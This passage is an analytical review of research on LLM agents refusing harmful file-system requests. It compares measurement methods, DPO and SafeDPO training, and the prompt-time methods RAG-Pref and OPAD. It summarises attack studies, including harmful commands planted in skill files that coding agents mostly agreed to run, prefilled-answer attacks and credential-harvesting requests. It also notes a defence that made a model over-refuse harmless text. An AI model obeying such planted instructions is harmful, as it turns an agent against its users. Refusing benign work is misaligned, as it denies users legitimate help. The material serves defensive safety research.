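The usual formula for confidence intervals is unreliable for small tests, especially when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions and stays between 0% and 100%.

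For Llama's majority rate of 99.1%, the usual formula gives a range of about 97% to 101%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 95% to 99.8%. For the strict rate of 79.8%, the Wilson interval is about 71% to 86%, so the data suggest that the model fails on about 14% to 29% of requests by the strict measure.

Taking ten answers per request helps less than one might think. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the uncertainty of a mean score into two parts:

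Var(mean) = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*.

Here *V* is the variation between requests, *W* is the average variation between answers to the same request, and *K* is the number of answers per request. More answers per request reduce only the part due to *W*. If some requests are much harder to refuse than others, that difference remains no matter how many times the model answers each one.

Miller works through a case in which the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. For 115 requests, this gives a margin of about 9.1 points with one answer per request and 5.8 points with ten. Treating the 1,150 answers as separate requests would give a margin of 2.9 points, which is far too small. For the strict and majority rates, each request still counts as a single yes or no, so the margin of up to nine points still applies.

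The uncertainty is larger when comparing two methods. If each method had its own set of 115 requests and refused about half of them, the two rates would need to differ by about 13 points before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Halloran gave every method the same requests, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Miller recommends averaging the differences on each request, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. This requires the results for individual requests, not just overall rates.

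These intervals describe how the score might change with more requests from the same pipeline. They do not account for the limits of the dataset, and a new server or a human attacker could change the score much more.

### Refusals, missing calls and failed attacks

Halloran's judge checks only for refusals, but an attack can also fail because the model never makes the harmful tool call or because the call itself fails.

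*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026) shows that these outcomes can differ widely. Yang, Fu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, two agents that write software and can run commands. They planted harmful commands in skill files, which are instructions an agent loads to learn how to do a particular kind of task. Six language models each wrote innocent-sounding descriptions for 471 commands, producing 2,826 malicious skills. The user asked only for a simple web app, but the skill file presented the harmful command as a required setup step.

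This is indirect prompt injection, not an FBA typed by the user. The agents also had a command line instead of MCP file tools, and every action was approved automatically. The success rates therefore do not apply to Halloran's setting, but Yang and colleagues' outcome categories are useful for any refusal test. The table combines their results for both agents over 5,629 completed runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
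|---|---|---|
| Declared that it would run the command, or ran it | 4,786 | 85.0% |
| Never mentioned the planted step | 421 | 7.5% |
| Mentioned the step but neither committed to it nor refused | 236 | 4.2% |
| Recognised the danger and refused | 112 | 1.99% |
| Skipped the step as irrelevant to the web app | 74 | 1.3% |

The attack failed in 843 runs by this measure, but the agent explicitly refused in only 112 of them. Counting every failure as a refusal would give a refusal rate of 15%, more than seven times the true figure. Most of the other failures were closer to luck, since an agent that overlooks a planted step in one run may notice and follow it in another.

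Skipping the step as irrelevant is a more useful kind of failure. Qwen Code did this 74 times and Gemini CLI never did. An agent that keeps to the user's task can avoid some planted instructions without recognising them as attacks. This does not protect it against an FBA, where the harmful action is the user's task.

Counting only completed attacks would have distorted the results in the opposite direction, making the agents look almost perfectly safe even though they had agreed to the attack 85% of the time. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the command ran in just one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to a 120-second limit per run and a restricted test environment, which tended to stop agents after they had announced what they would do. Declared intent is the better measure here, but it doesn't show how many of the commands would have worked.

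Labelling intent is also difficult. Yang and colleagues used three small language models as judges and took the majority verdict. On the Qwen Code runs, the success rate was 94.8% by one judge's labels, 72.3% by another's and 22.4% by the third's. Qwen Code often mentioned the planted step and then moved on to the web app, so its intent was unclear. One of the researchers labelled 220 disputed runs from both agents without seeing the judges' votes and agreed with the majority in about 94% of them. The Qwen Code result would have been unreliable with only one judge, and Halloran's test relies on a single pipeline in which most labels are not checked a second time.

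Incoherent answers cause a similar problem. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at the highest temperature, but suggests that the models may have been less coherent rather than safer. Broadwater counts gibberish as a separate category of failure. Halloran's judge has only two labels, so it must label a garbled answer as either refusal or compliance.

The same two labels cover a wide range of behaviour on FBAs. In one of Halloran's examples, a small Llama model responds to the request for credentials in log files by asking about the user's directory structure. This counts as compliance, which is right if the aim is to measure willingness, but the model has not yet read a file and might not find the right one. A strict refusal rate of 20% therefore does not mean that 80% of the attacks would succeed. Measuring the success rate requires tests that score the tool call itself.

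## How far does preference training improve refusal?

Preference training made most of the open models in Halloran's experiments better at refusing FBAs, but the highest mean refusal rate after training was only 47%, up from 32%. Two reasoning models hardly changed. The reason for such small gains is still unclear, although the training method may partly explain them.

### How DPO works

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. Older methods first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

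Training starts with two identical copies of the model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed while the other learns. For each response in a pair, the software calculates how far training has shifted its probability:

*s*(*y*) = log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)].

Here *x* is the request and *y* is the response. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the learning copy produces *y*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the reference. The shift *s* is zero at the start, positive if training has made the response more likely, and negative if less likely.

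If *y*⁺ is the preferred response and *y*⁻ the dispreferred one, the loss for the pair is

*L* = −log σ(β[*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)]).

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the learning copy stays to the reference, and a smaller β lets it move further away. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of *L* over all pairs. (Halloran's 2026 paper prints this loss under an instruction to maximise it. That would teach the model to prefer the attacks, so it is presumably a misprint.)

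Suppose the request is to add an intruder's login key. The reference refuses with a probability of 2% and makes the harmful tool call with a probability of 10%, and β is 0.1. The table shows the loss before training and after two possible outcomes. (Real responses are long and have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| | Probability of the refusal | Probability of the harmful call | Loss |
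|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 10% | 0.693 |
| Refusal becomes common | 20% | 1% | 0.489 |
| Both become rare | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.489 |

When the refusal becomes common, its shift is log 10 = 2.30 and the harmful call's shift is log 0.1 = −2.30. Multiplying the difference by β gives 0.46. Since σ(0.46) is 0.613, the loss is −log 0.613 = 0.489.

DPO only compares how much the probabilities of the refusal and the compliant response shift, so the loss is exactly the same when both become rare, even though the refusal is now ten times less likely than before training. The rest of the probability goes to responses outside the pair, some of which may be other ways of complying.

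Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, identify this as a weakness of DPO for teaching refusals. They also show that the updates get weaker as the gap between the two responses grows. In the example, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 to 0.387 in both outcomes. Training therefore slows once the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful response, even if the model is still unlikely to refuse.

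### What SafeDPO adds

SafeDPO is a variant of DPO that also uses a label for each response, safe or unsafe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, make two changes. They first reorder the pairs: if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, and if both are unsafe, the pair is dropped. They then add a safety margin, Δ, to the loss:

*L* = −log σ(β[*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)] − (*h*⁻ − *h*⁺)Δ).

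*h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are 1 if the corresponding response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The margin applies only when a safe response is paired with an unsafe one. With Δ set to 10, the value Kim and colleagues used in their main comparison, the update weight in the login-key example starts at almost 1 and stays there. This largely prevents the weakening of updates that Zhao and colleagues describe. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best possible solution unchanged, though *BSO* (2026), which proposes another safety-training method, calls the margin a heuristic.

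The reordering changes nothing on Halloran's data, because the refusal is already the preferred response in every FBA pair and both responses in a TB pair are harmless. The margin should also vanish on TB pairs, so SafeDPO amounts to ordinary DPO with a margin that pushes harder toward refusal on FBA pairs.

Kim and colleagues tested something similar on a model with 7 billion parameters. After ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by harmlessness, the model gave harmless responses to 76.8% of test prompts. Adding a margin of 10 raised this to 93.9%, and full SafeDPO reached 97.2%. The margin's 17-point gain is large, although they regard its effect as modest. Given these results, SafeDPO should also help noticeably with FBAs.

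### What the pairs teach

In Halloran's FBA pairs, the preferred response is always the same refusal message, and the rejected response contains the harmful tool calls. In the TB pairs, the preferred response is the correct tool call, and the rejected one uses an opposite tool.

The TB pairs teach the model to choose the right tool and keep examples of useful work in training that would otherwise consist entirely of refusals. But no TB pair has a refusal as the worse response, so nothing directly penalises a false refusal. The loss on a TB pair can fall even if the correct call becomes less likely, as long as the wrong call's likelihood falls more.

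The wrong calls are also rather easy to identify. When the request is to read a file, a model can rule out `write_file` with hardly any understanding of the request. A pair that changes only the tool doesn't train the model to judge the path, the inserted text or the purpose of an edit.

The FBA pairs have a different gap, because their dispreferred responses contain only tool calls, while models often comply in prose before they make any call. In the earlier example of the request for credentials in log files, Llama-3.2-1B replied both before and after DPO that it would be happy to help. Training can make harmful calls much rarer without reducing this kind of reply.

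The number of pairs is uncertain. Halloran reports 4,410, but the training set has 1,035 FBAs and 1,035 TB requests, which would give 2,070 pairs at one per request. Several wrong-tool responses for each TB request could account for the extra pairs, but that would take an average of about 3.3 per request, and neither paper describes this. A misprint seems more likely because 2,070 pairs contain 4,140 responses, which becomes 4,410 if two digits are swapped. The number of pairs can't be worked out from the reported 15,000 training steps because Halloran does not give the batch size.

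### Refusal rates before and after training

Halloran trained the models with QLoRA, which compresses the original model, freezes it and trains small added matrices called adapters. The adapters had rank 16, a measure of their size, and were added to every linear layer. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 5 × 10⁻⁷, with a gradual warm-up and decline. Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Halloran's 2025 paper gives these settings, and the 2026 paper refers to the same recipe of 15 epochs and 15,000 steps. Neither paper gives β, but Halloran left unlisted settings at their defaults, and the software usually sets β to 0.1 by default.

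The 2026 paper reports these mean refusal rates on the FBA test set:

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 19% |

On average, DPO added eight percentage points to the refusal rate and SafeDPO about ten. Halloran reports the gains as average factors of 1.4 and 1.6. Llama-3.2-1B raises both factors considerably because its refusal rate started low and at least doubled. Without that model, both are about 1.2.

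SafeDPO beat ordinary DPO by nine points on Llama-3.2-1B and by at most two on the other models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SafeDPO did slightly worse than no training. One point is only about 12 of the 1,150 sampled answers, so differences of one or two points mean little. Halloran does not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

In the 2025 paper, DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusal rate from 23.8% to 34%, the highest among the paper's DPO-trained models. Llama-3.2-1B reached 23.9%.

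The strict and mean rates are surprisingly close for Llama-3.2-1B. Its mean rate after DPO was 31.4%, so if both papers describe the same run, about three quarters of its refusals came from requests that it refused every time. DPO seems to have made the model refuse some kinds of request consistently and the rest rarely. If DPO had raised the refusal rate evenly across all requests, the strict rate would have been close to zero.

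The averages in the 2025 paper are not usable. It reports an average strict rate of 8.5% before training and 6.7% after DPO across eight models, but the two DPO-trained Llama models alone would bring the average to 7.2% even if the other six never refused reliably. The 6.7% figure must therefore be wrong or measure something different. The paper also claims an average improvement of 87%. That claim alone might be compatible with a decline in the average rate, because an average of relative improvements can differ greatly from the change in the average rate.

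### Other loss functions and longer training

Halloran tried two ways of improving DPO's results. One was to train Llama-3.2-1B with ten preference losses, including versions meant to handle noisy labels or to anchor the probability of the preferred response. The standard loss did best, with the mean rate of 31.4% and strict rate of 23.9% given above. Its strict rate was on average 2.1 times that of the alternatives.

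The standard loss was therefore a reasonable choice among the ten, at least for this model. But Llama-3.2-1B gained more from DPO than any other model in the table, so the result may not hold for models that barely improved with DPO. The comparison also omits supervised fine-tuning, a basic alternative that trains the model to produce the refusal without comparing it with another response.

The other experiment extended DPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 15 epochs to 90, a six-fold increase that Halloran calls four-fold. The training loss levelled off within the first 15 epochs, and the extra training made little difference to refusals. Runs of 30 and 90 epochs both doubled the model's original strict rate, but other ratios in the paper imply that the original rate was about 1.8%, so the model still reliably refused fewer than one request in 25.

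A flat training loss with so few refusals has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to refuse the training requests but not new ones, or it may have satisfied the loss without learning to refuse at all, as in the example where both responses became rare. Testing the model on its training requests would show which explanation is right, but Halloran reports refusal rates only for the test set.

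### Why reasoning models barely respond

Both DeepSeek models in the table are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. DeepSeek made them by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of R1, its larger reasoning model.

DPO raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B by eight points, from 35%, and that of DeepSeek's 8B Llama model by one point, from 14%. The two models have the same architecture and size, so their earlier training probably explains the differences in starting rates and gains. Halloran's 2025 paper suggests that the cause is GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind R1's reasoning, but DeepSeek's model differs from ordinary Llama in other ways too.

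The format of the refusals is another possible cause. A fixed refusal message presumably contains no reasoning, whereas these models normally reason before answering. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. Those tokens often determine whether a chat model refuses, but in a reasoning model they only begin the reasoning, which may run to hundreds of words before any decision.

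One of Halloran's examples fits this account. After DPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still responded to the vague request for temporary authenticated access with reasoning that led to an explanation of the available tools and a plan to reassure the user that they were secure. The obvious thing to try would be training on preference pairs that include reasoning leading to a refusal. The judge may also have missed some refusals late in long answers, although that would affect the rates both before and after training.

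### Possible reasons for the small gains

The results make it unlikely that Halloran's models, which have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, are too small to recognise an FBA. The smallest model gained the most from DPO, and the largest gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues also trained models from 1.5B to 13B with SafeDPO, and between 95.5% and 97.9% of their responses were harmless, with no clear trend by size. Their prompts were chat questions, which are easier to judge than file requests. However, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B refuses nearly all FBAs when its prompt includes examples from the same training data, so an 8B model is evidently large enough to tell these FBAs apart from legitimate requests.

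Halloran used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate Kim and colleagues used and a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues used. Adapters usually need a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so Halloran's looks very low. The 90-epoch run is evidence against the idea that the model only needed more updates, but it covered one model and kept the same recipe. A run at ten or twenty times the learning rate would take little compute and would help show whether the original rate was too low.

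Adapters alone are an unlikely cause. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO with rank-16 adapters on four models of 7B to 14B parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found a large shift towards safer behaviour. Rank-64 adapters gave roughly the same results. The models worked through simulated tool-use tasks, and Plaut tested them on tasks outside the training data.

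Most of Plaut's tasks, though, were legitimate but risky, such as freeing up disk space without deleting anything important. The safer response was often to gather more information or ask the user, so the training was mostly not about refusal. It also reduced helpfulness as it improved safety. The study shows that DPO with small adapters can substantially change how an agent uses its tools, but not that it can teach an agent to recognise an FBA.

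Halloran used one fixed refusal message for every attack, so the model saw no explanation of what was wrong with any particular request. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a different approach for a small language model. Its developers compared human-written refusals with refusals the model produced when instructed to, and chose the model's own as the preferred responses for DPO. Responses in a model's own style may be easier for it to learn.

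Plaut's results suggest this isn't essential. One of the four models, Mistral NeMo 12B, contributed nothing to the training data but had similar results to the others. A varied set of refusals might still work better than a single message, because the model could learn which features of a request each refusal refers to, but Halloran did not test this.

Halloran may have had too little data. That training set had 1,035 FBAs, while Kim and colleagues had about 27,000 training entries and the Index developers built more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety combined. Repeating the same FBAs for 90 epochs does not make them more varied, so the longer run doesn't show whether more FBAs would help.

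Training on more data can also make a model rely on surface features. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines a defence against indirect prompt injection trained with DPO on 30,000 preference examples. The model learned to refuse when text looked like an attack, even if the text was harmless. FBAs have few of these surface features, so matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests would probably help more than a larger number of unmatched ones.

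How much the weakness in DPO's loss matters depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues compared DPO with supervised refusal training on Llama-3-8B. In one test, the attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. This worked 55% of the time on the original model, 21% after DPO and 7% after supervised training. The two methods did about equally well against two other kinds of attack, which add text to the request. Neither method helped much against attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

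An FBA doesn't supply the start of an answer, so the test where DPO fell furthest behind is also the least like Halloran's. Two papers on safety training suggest more general problems. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) finds that models remain vulnerable to indirectly worded harmful requests after supervised training, reinforcement learning or DPO, and attributes this to shallow alignment without much reasoning. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports severe overfitting in safety training and links it to uneven learning from the preferred and dispreferred responses. Overfitting is plausible after 15 passes through about a thousand attacks.

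Halloran's experiments directly address only two of these explanations, the choice of preference loss and the length of training. The most likely cause seems to be the preference pairs, combined with a loss that a model can satisfy without refusing more often. Replacing the dispreferred tool calls with the model's own compliant answers would test this, ideally alongside a supervised baseline trained on the same data.

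### Replications and larger models

No independent group appears to have repeated the DPO experiment on MCP-FBAs, and there are no published results for models above 14B. The closest recent study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, and then measured how often they made harmful tool calls. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 in Hermes-3, but only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B.

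These changes are much larger than those Halloran found, but the requests were plainly harmful, and each result comes from a single training run. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls after training, but its rate of legitimate calls fell to 80.7%. The paper concludes that training on text refusals is not a reliable way to control tool use.

It also found that 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a genuine refusal in the text of the same turn. A judge that checks only the text for a refusal would count those turns as safe.

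## Can examples supplied at run time improve refusal?

Examples in the prompt improved refusal much more than preference training did for four of the five models in Halloran's 2026 experiments. Llama-3.1-8B refused 95% of the time with examples and no preference training, compared with 45% after SafeDPO. But the stored examples and the test attacks come from the same pipeline, so it is hard to tell how well the method would handle other attacks.

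### How RAG-Pref works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection of documents for text relevant to a request and adding that text to the model's prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to combine what a model learned in training with knowledge from an outside source. A company might use it to let a chatbot answer questions using the company's manuals.

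RAG-Pref, Halloran's method, retrieves examples of behaviour instead of facts. The developer first builds two stores, one of preferred examples and one of dispreferred examples. An embedding model converts each example into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a request arrives, the software then follows five steps:

1. It converts the request into numbers with the same embedding model.
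2. It ranks the preferred examples by their distance from the request and takes the nearest *k*.
3. It does the same with the dispreferred examples.
4. It adds both groups to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and tells the model to follow the first group and avoid the second.
5. The model generates its response in the usual way.

For the earlier request to look for credentials in a program's log files, the nearest preferred example might be a request to read a log and summarise its errors, and the nearest dispreferred example might be a request to collect passwords from another program's settings. The request involves log files like the first example and seeks credentials like the second, so the model has to determine which similarity matters.

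The earlier response that mentioned security and then offered a way to search the files came from Llama-3.2-1B with RAG-Pref but no preference training. After DPO, the same model with RAG-Pref refused, on the grounds that reviewing system logs without permission could be a security risk.

RAG-Pref can change how often the model refuses this request, but it retrieves the same examples whether the sender is an engineer or a thief, so it cannot distinguish between them.

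Halloran's two papers describe the stores differently. In the 2025 version, the preferred store holds legitimate requests from the training set and the dispreferred store holds attacks. The model therefore gets no example of a refusal and has to infer that avoiding an attack means declining it. The 2026 version fills the stores with the preferred and dispreferred responses from the DPO pairs, so the preferred store should also contain 1,035 copies of the fixed refusal message, one for each training attack. Because identical messages are equally far from any request, once one copy is among the nearest examples, other copies would take all the remaining places unless the software removes duplicates.

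### OPAD, the rival method

*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OPAD, which also needs no training. OPAD uses a written principle, such as an instruction to be harmless, to change the probability of each token as the model generates it.

At every step, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token twice. Let *q* be the probability with the principle in the prompt and *q*₀ the probability without it. OPAD then samples from new probabilities *p*, where

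*p* ∝ *q* · exp[(1/β) log(*q*/*q*₀)].

Tokens that the principle made more likely get a further boost, and a smaller β makes the boost stronger. (The published formula also includes a term for the previous token. That token is already fixed, so the term is the same for every candidate and cancels out.)

Suppose a model begins its response with either a refusal or an offer to help, and the probability of a refusal is 10% without the principle and 30% with it. OPAD raises the 30% to 62% if β is 1, or to 46% if β is 2.

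Too strong a boost can make the responses worse. Zhu and colleagues tested OPAD on requests for a particular style or expertise. With β at 1, its responses won 57.0% of comparisons and lost 18.8%. With β at 0.5, which makes the boost stronger, they won 39.0% and lost 48.8%.

### Refusal rates with each method

Halloran tested both methods on the original models and on the versions trained with DPO and SafeDPO. The table gives mean refusal rates on the FBA test set.

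| Model | Original | OPAD | DPO + OPAD | SafeDPO + OPAD | RAG-Pref | DPO + RAG-Pref | SafeDPO + RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | – | – | – | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 47% | 37% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 59% | 61% | 66% | 28% | 58% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 44% | 47% | 45% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 41% | 44% | 46% | 64% | 68% | 64% |

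Without any training, RAG-Pref raised the refusal rate of every model, by an average of 39 percentage points. The two DeepSeek reasoning models, which had hardly improved with DPO, reached refusal rates of 59% to 68%. They still carried out or accepted about a third or more of the attacks.

OPAD did better than RAG-Pref in two cases, both with Llama-3.2-1B. It led by 31 points on the original model and by three after DPO, but RAG-Pref led by 22 points after SafeDPO. OPAD also reduced the refusal rate of the SafeDPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 37%, and Halloran could not get it to work with Gemma-2-2B.

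The large gain from OPAD on the smallest model is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' tests on Llama models, which used conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The smallest Llama model gained most in those tests. OPAD's responses beat the ordinary ones in 38.3% of comparisons and lost in 17.5% with Llama-3.2-1B, but won only 16.5% and lost 13.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. In older model families, however, Zhu and colleagues found OPAD most effective on mid-sized models.

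The comparison between OPAD and RAG-Pref is also uneven because RAG-Pref had a store of attacks similar to the test attacks, while OPAD had only a general principle. A fairer test would include a third condition with just a plain instruction to refuse harmful file requests, with no examples and no change to the token probabilities. Without it, we can't tell how much of RAG-Pref's gain came from the examples and how much from the accompanying instruction.

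Reminders can help on their own. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text refused less often as they made more tool calls. Putting the user's original request and image back into the prompt made every tested model more likely to refuse. A reminder might help Halloran's models less, because they were responding to a fresh request rather than one followed by a long series of tool results.

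Halloran describes RAG-Pref as a "test-time reminder" of what a model learned during preference training, because the stores and the DPO pairs contain the same data. This description fits Llama-3.2-1B well, since its refusal rate was 40% with SafeDPO alone, 28% with RAG-Pref alone and 88% with both. It doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B reached 95% with RAG-Pref without having trained on any of the examples. For that model, RAG-Pref supplied new information, and later training added almost nothing.

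Strict refusal rates, which count an attack as refused only if the model refuses it in all ten attempts, are lower. In the 2025 paper, RAG-Pref raised the original Llama-3.1-8B's strict rate from 23.8% to 73.4%. The 14B reasoning model reached only 24.8% with DPO and RAG-Pref combined, so it complied at least once with about three quarters of the attacks.

### Why ordinary retrieval can reduce refusal

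Halloran also compared RAG-Pref with ordinary RAG. In the 2026 paper, RAG-Pref's refusal rates were on average 2.8 times those of ordinary RAG. Ordinary RAG made Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuse less often than with no retrieval.

In the 2025 paper, Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusal rate was 40 times as high with RAG-Pref as with ordinary RAG. This implies that the model reliably refused only about 2% of attacks with ordinary RAG, down from 23.8% with no retrieval. For Gemma-2-2B the ratio was 1.1, so the attack examples made little difference.

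In that experiment, the store for ordinary RAG contained only legitimate requests. The drop most likely happened because every retrieved example showed a request the agent should complete, and the model treated the attack the same way. Halloran's 2026 paper suggests instead that ordinary RAG retrieves attack examples and the model mistakes them for behaviour to follow. That can't explain the 2025 result, because the store held no attacks.

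Retrieved text can weaken refusal even when it contains no examples of behaviour. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. About 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and the model still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets, so harmful paragraphs were not the main cause. The model sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes or added dangerous details from its training.

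The effect depends on the model and the supplied text. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five models on 346 harmful questions and varied the content of the documents supplied with them. Unsafe answers were most common when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their normal rate or below, while Qwen-2.5-7B did so more often than with no documents. The models behaved most safely with random documents, which suggests that a longer prompt does not by itself weaken refusal.

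Some of that safety came from models saying that the documents lacked the information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count this separately from unwillingness to help. The distinction also matters for a file agent, since a model that declines because it can't find the right file may comply once someone supplies the path.

Warnings do not necessarily help either. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had eight models read real web pages before responding to harmful requests. Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour or warned of its risks increased harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. The models supplied the harmful details themselves rather than taking them from the pages.

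This is a challenge for RAG-Pref, whose dispreferred examples are also relevant to the harmful request and carry a negative label. But Nawal and colleagues told the models to base their responses on the page, while RAG-Pref tells the model to avoid the behaviour in the examples. RAG-Pref also puts its text straight into the prompt, which was safer on average in Nawal and colleagues' tests. The same pages led to a harmfulness score of 2.47 out of 5 when placed in the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched them with a tool.

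Retrieved text can also disrupt a separate safety classifier. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved text changed the verdicts of classifiers that check requests in 10.9% of cases and classifiers that check responses in 8.4%. Most of the changes were for the worse. A developer who adds RAG-Pref to a product with its own classifier should therefore test the two together.

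### How many bad examples to show

Before RAG-Pref, researchers had used negative examples in prompts, though mostly to improve accuracy rather than safety. *C-ICL* (2024) tested prompts that mixed correct and incorrect examples on tasks such as finding names in a text. With the total number of examples fixed, results tended to improve at first as the share of incorrect ones grew, then fluctuated. Too many incorrect examples can add noise and make it unclear which kind the model should imitate.

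*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) avoids this risk by using each retrieved negative example to find a similar positive one, then showing the model only the positive one. With file requests, this method could find the legitimate requests that most resemble an attack, providing something close to the matched pairs missing from Halloran's dataset. On its own, it would probably encourage compliance, given how ordinary RAG performed.

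RAG-Pref retrieves the same number of examples from each store. Halloran does not report results for other proportions or values of *k*, so the best mix for refusal is unknown.

### Time and memory

Halloran measured the computing resources each method used for the 14B reasoning model on a single Nvidia L40S, a data-centre graphics processor. The middle column of figures shows the time each method needed to respond to the FBA test set.

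| Method | Training or preparation | Time to respond | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
| RAG-Pref | About 6 seconds | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | None | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

RAG-Pref needs almost no preparation, but its longer prompts make responses about 29% slower than a DPO-trained model's. The extra time would add up to DPO's training time after about 33 runs of the test set. A developer might accept the delay because RAG-Pref raised this model's mean refusal rate by 48 points, compared with two for DPO.

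In Halloran's measurements, OPAD took nearly four times as long as the DPO-trained model and used more than five times the memory. Zhu and colleagues had found that OPAD only doubled the time per token and did not increase peak memory. Their memory totals of about 14 GB include the model itself, which would hide a small increase, while Halloran's much lower figures appear to cover only the memory that each response adds.

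RAG-Pref is also easier to deploy than OPAD because it changes only the prompt. A developer could use it with a commercial model over the internet, whereas OPAD needs the full token probabilities at each step. Halloran's refusal results for RAG-Pref cover only open models.

### Do the bad examples add information?

Halloran presents a proof that dispreferred examples add information beyond what ordinary RAG provides. It uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *X* be the request, *Y* the response, *Z*⁺ the preferred examples and *Z*⁻ the dispreferred ones. A standard rule of information theory splits the information in both sets of examples into two parts:

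*I*(*Y*; *Z*⁺, *Z*⁻ | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z*⁺ | *X*) + *I*(*Y*; *Z*⁻ | *X*, *Z*⁺).

The left side is the information RAG-Pref provides about the response. The first term on the right is the information ordinary RAG provides, and Halloran calls the last term contrastive information. Mutual information is never negative, so RAG-Pref provides at least as much information as ordinary RAG.

To show that adding dispreferred examples provides strictly more information, Halloran assumes that they come from a different distribution than the preferred examples and that adding them changes the probabilities of the model's responses. Halloran then proves from these assumptions that the contrastive information is greater than zero.

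The assumption about changing probabilities is already very close to that conclusion. The last step also has a gap, because Halloran equates contrastive information with the average difference between the model's response probabilities with and without *Z*⁻ in the prompt. Mutual information depends on how the response varies when the examples vary for the same request. With a fixed store, RAG-Pref always retrieves the same examples for a given request, so the examples carry no mutual information about the response once the request is known. The argument does support the weaker claim that the examples have some effect if they change the model's probabilities.

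Even a valid proof would not show that the effect is an improvement. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with an attack, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the examples raise its refusal rate to 95%, the uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits, but it falls by the same amount if they lower the rate to 5%. The information gained therefore doesn't show whether the examples made the model refuse more attacks or fewer.

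Halloran estimated how much dispreferred examples contributed on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, using five versions of Llama-3-8B. At each token, Halloran measured how far the retrieved examples shifted the model's probabilities from their usual values, first with the preferred examples alone and then with both sets. The dispreferred examples accounted for 0.07% to 0.68% of the combined shift.

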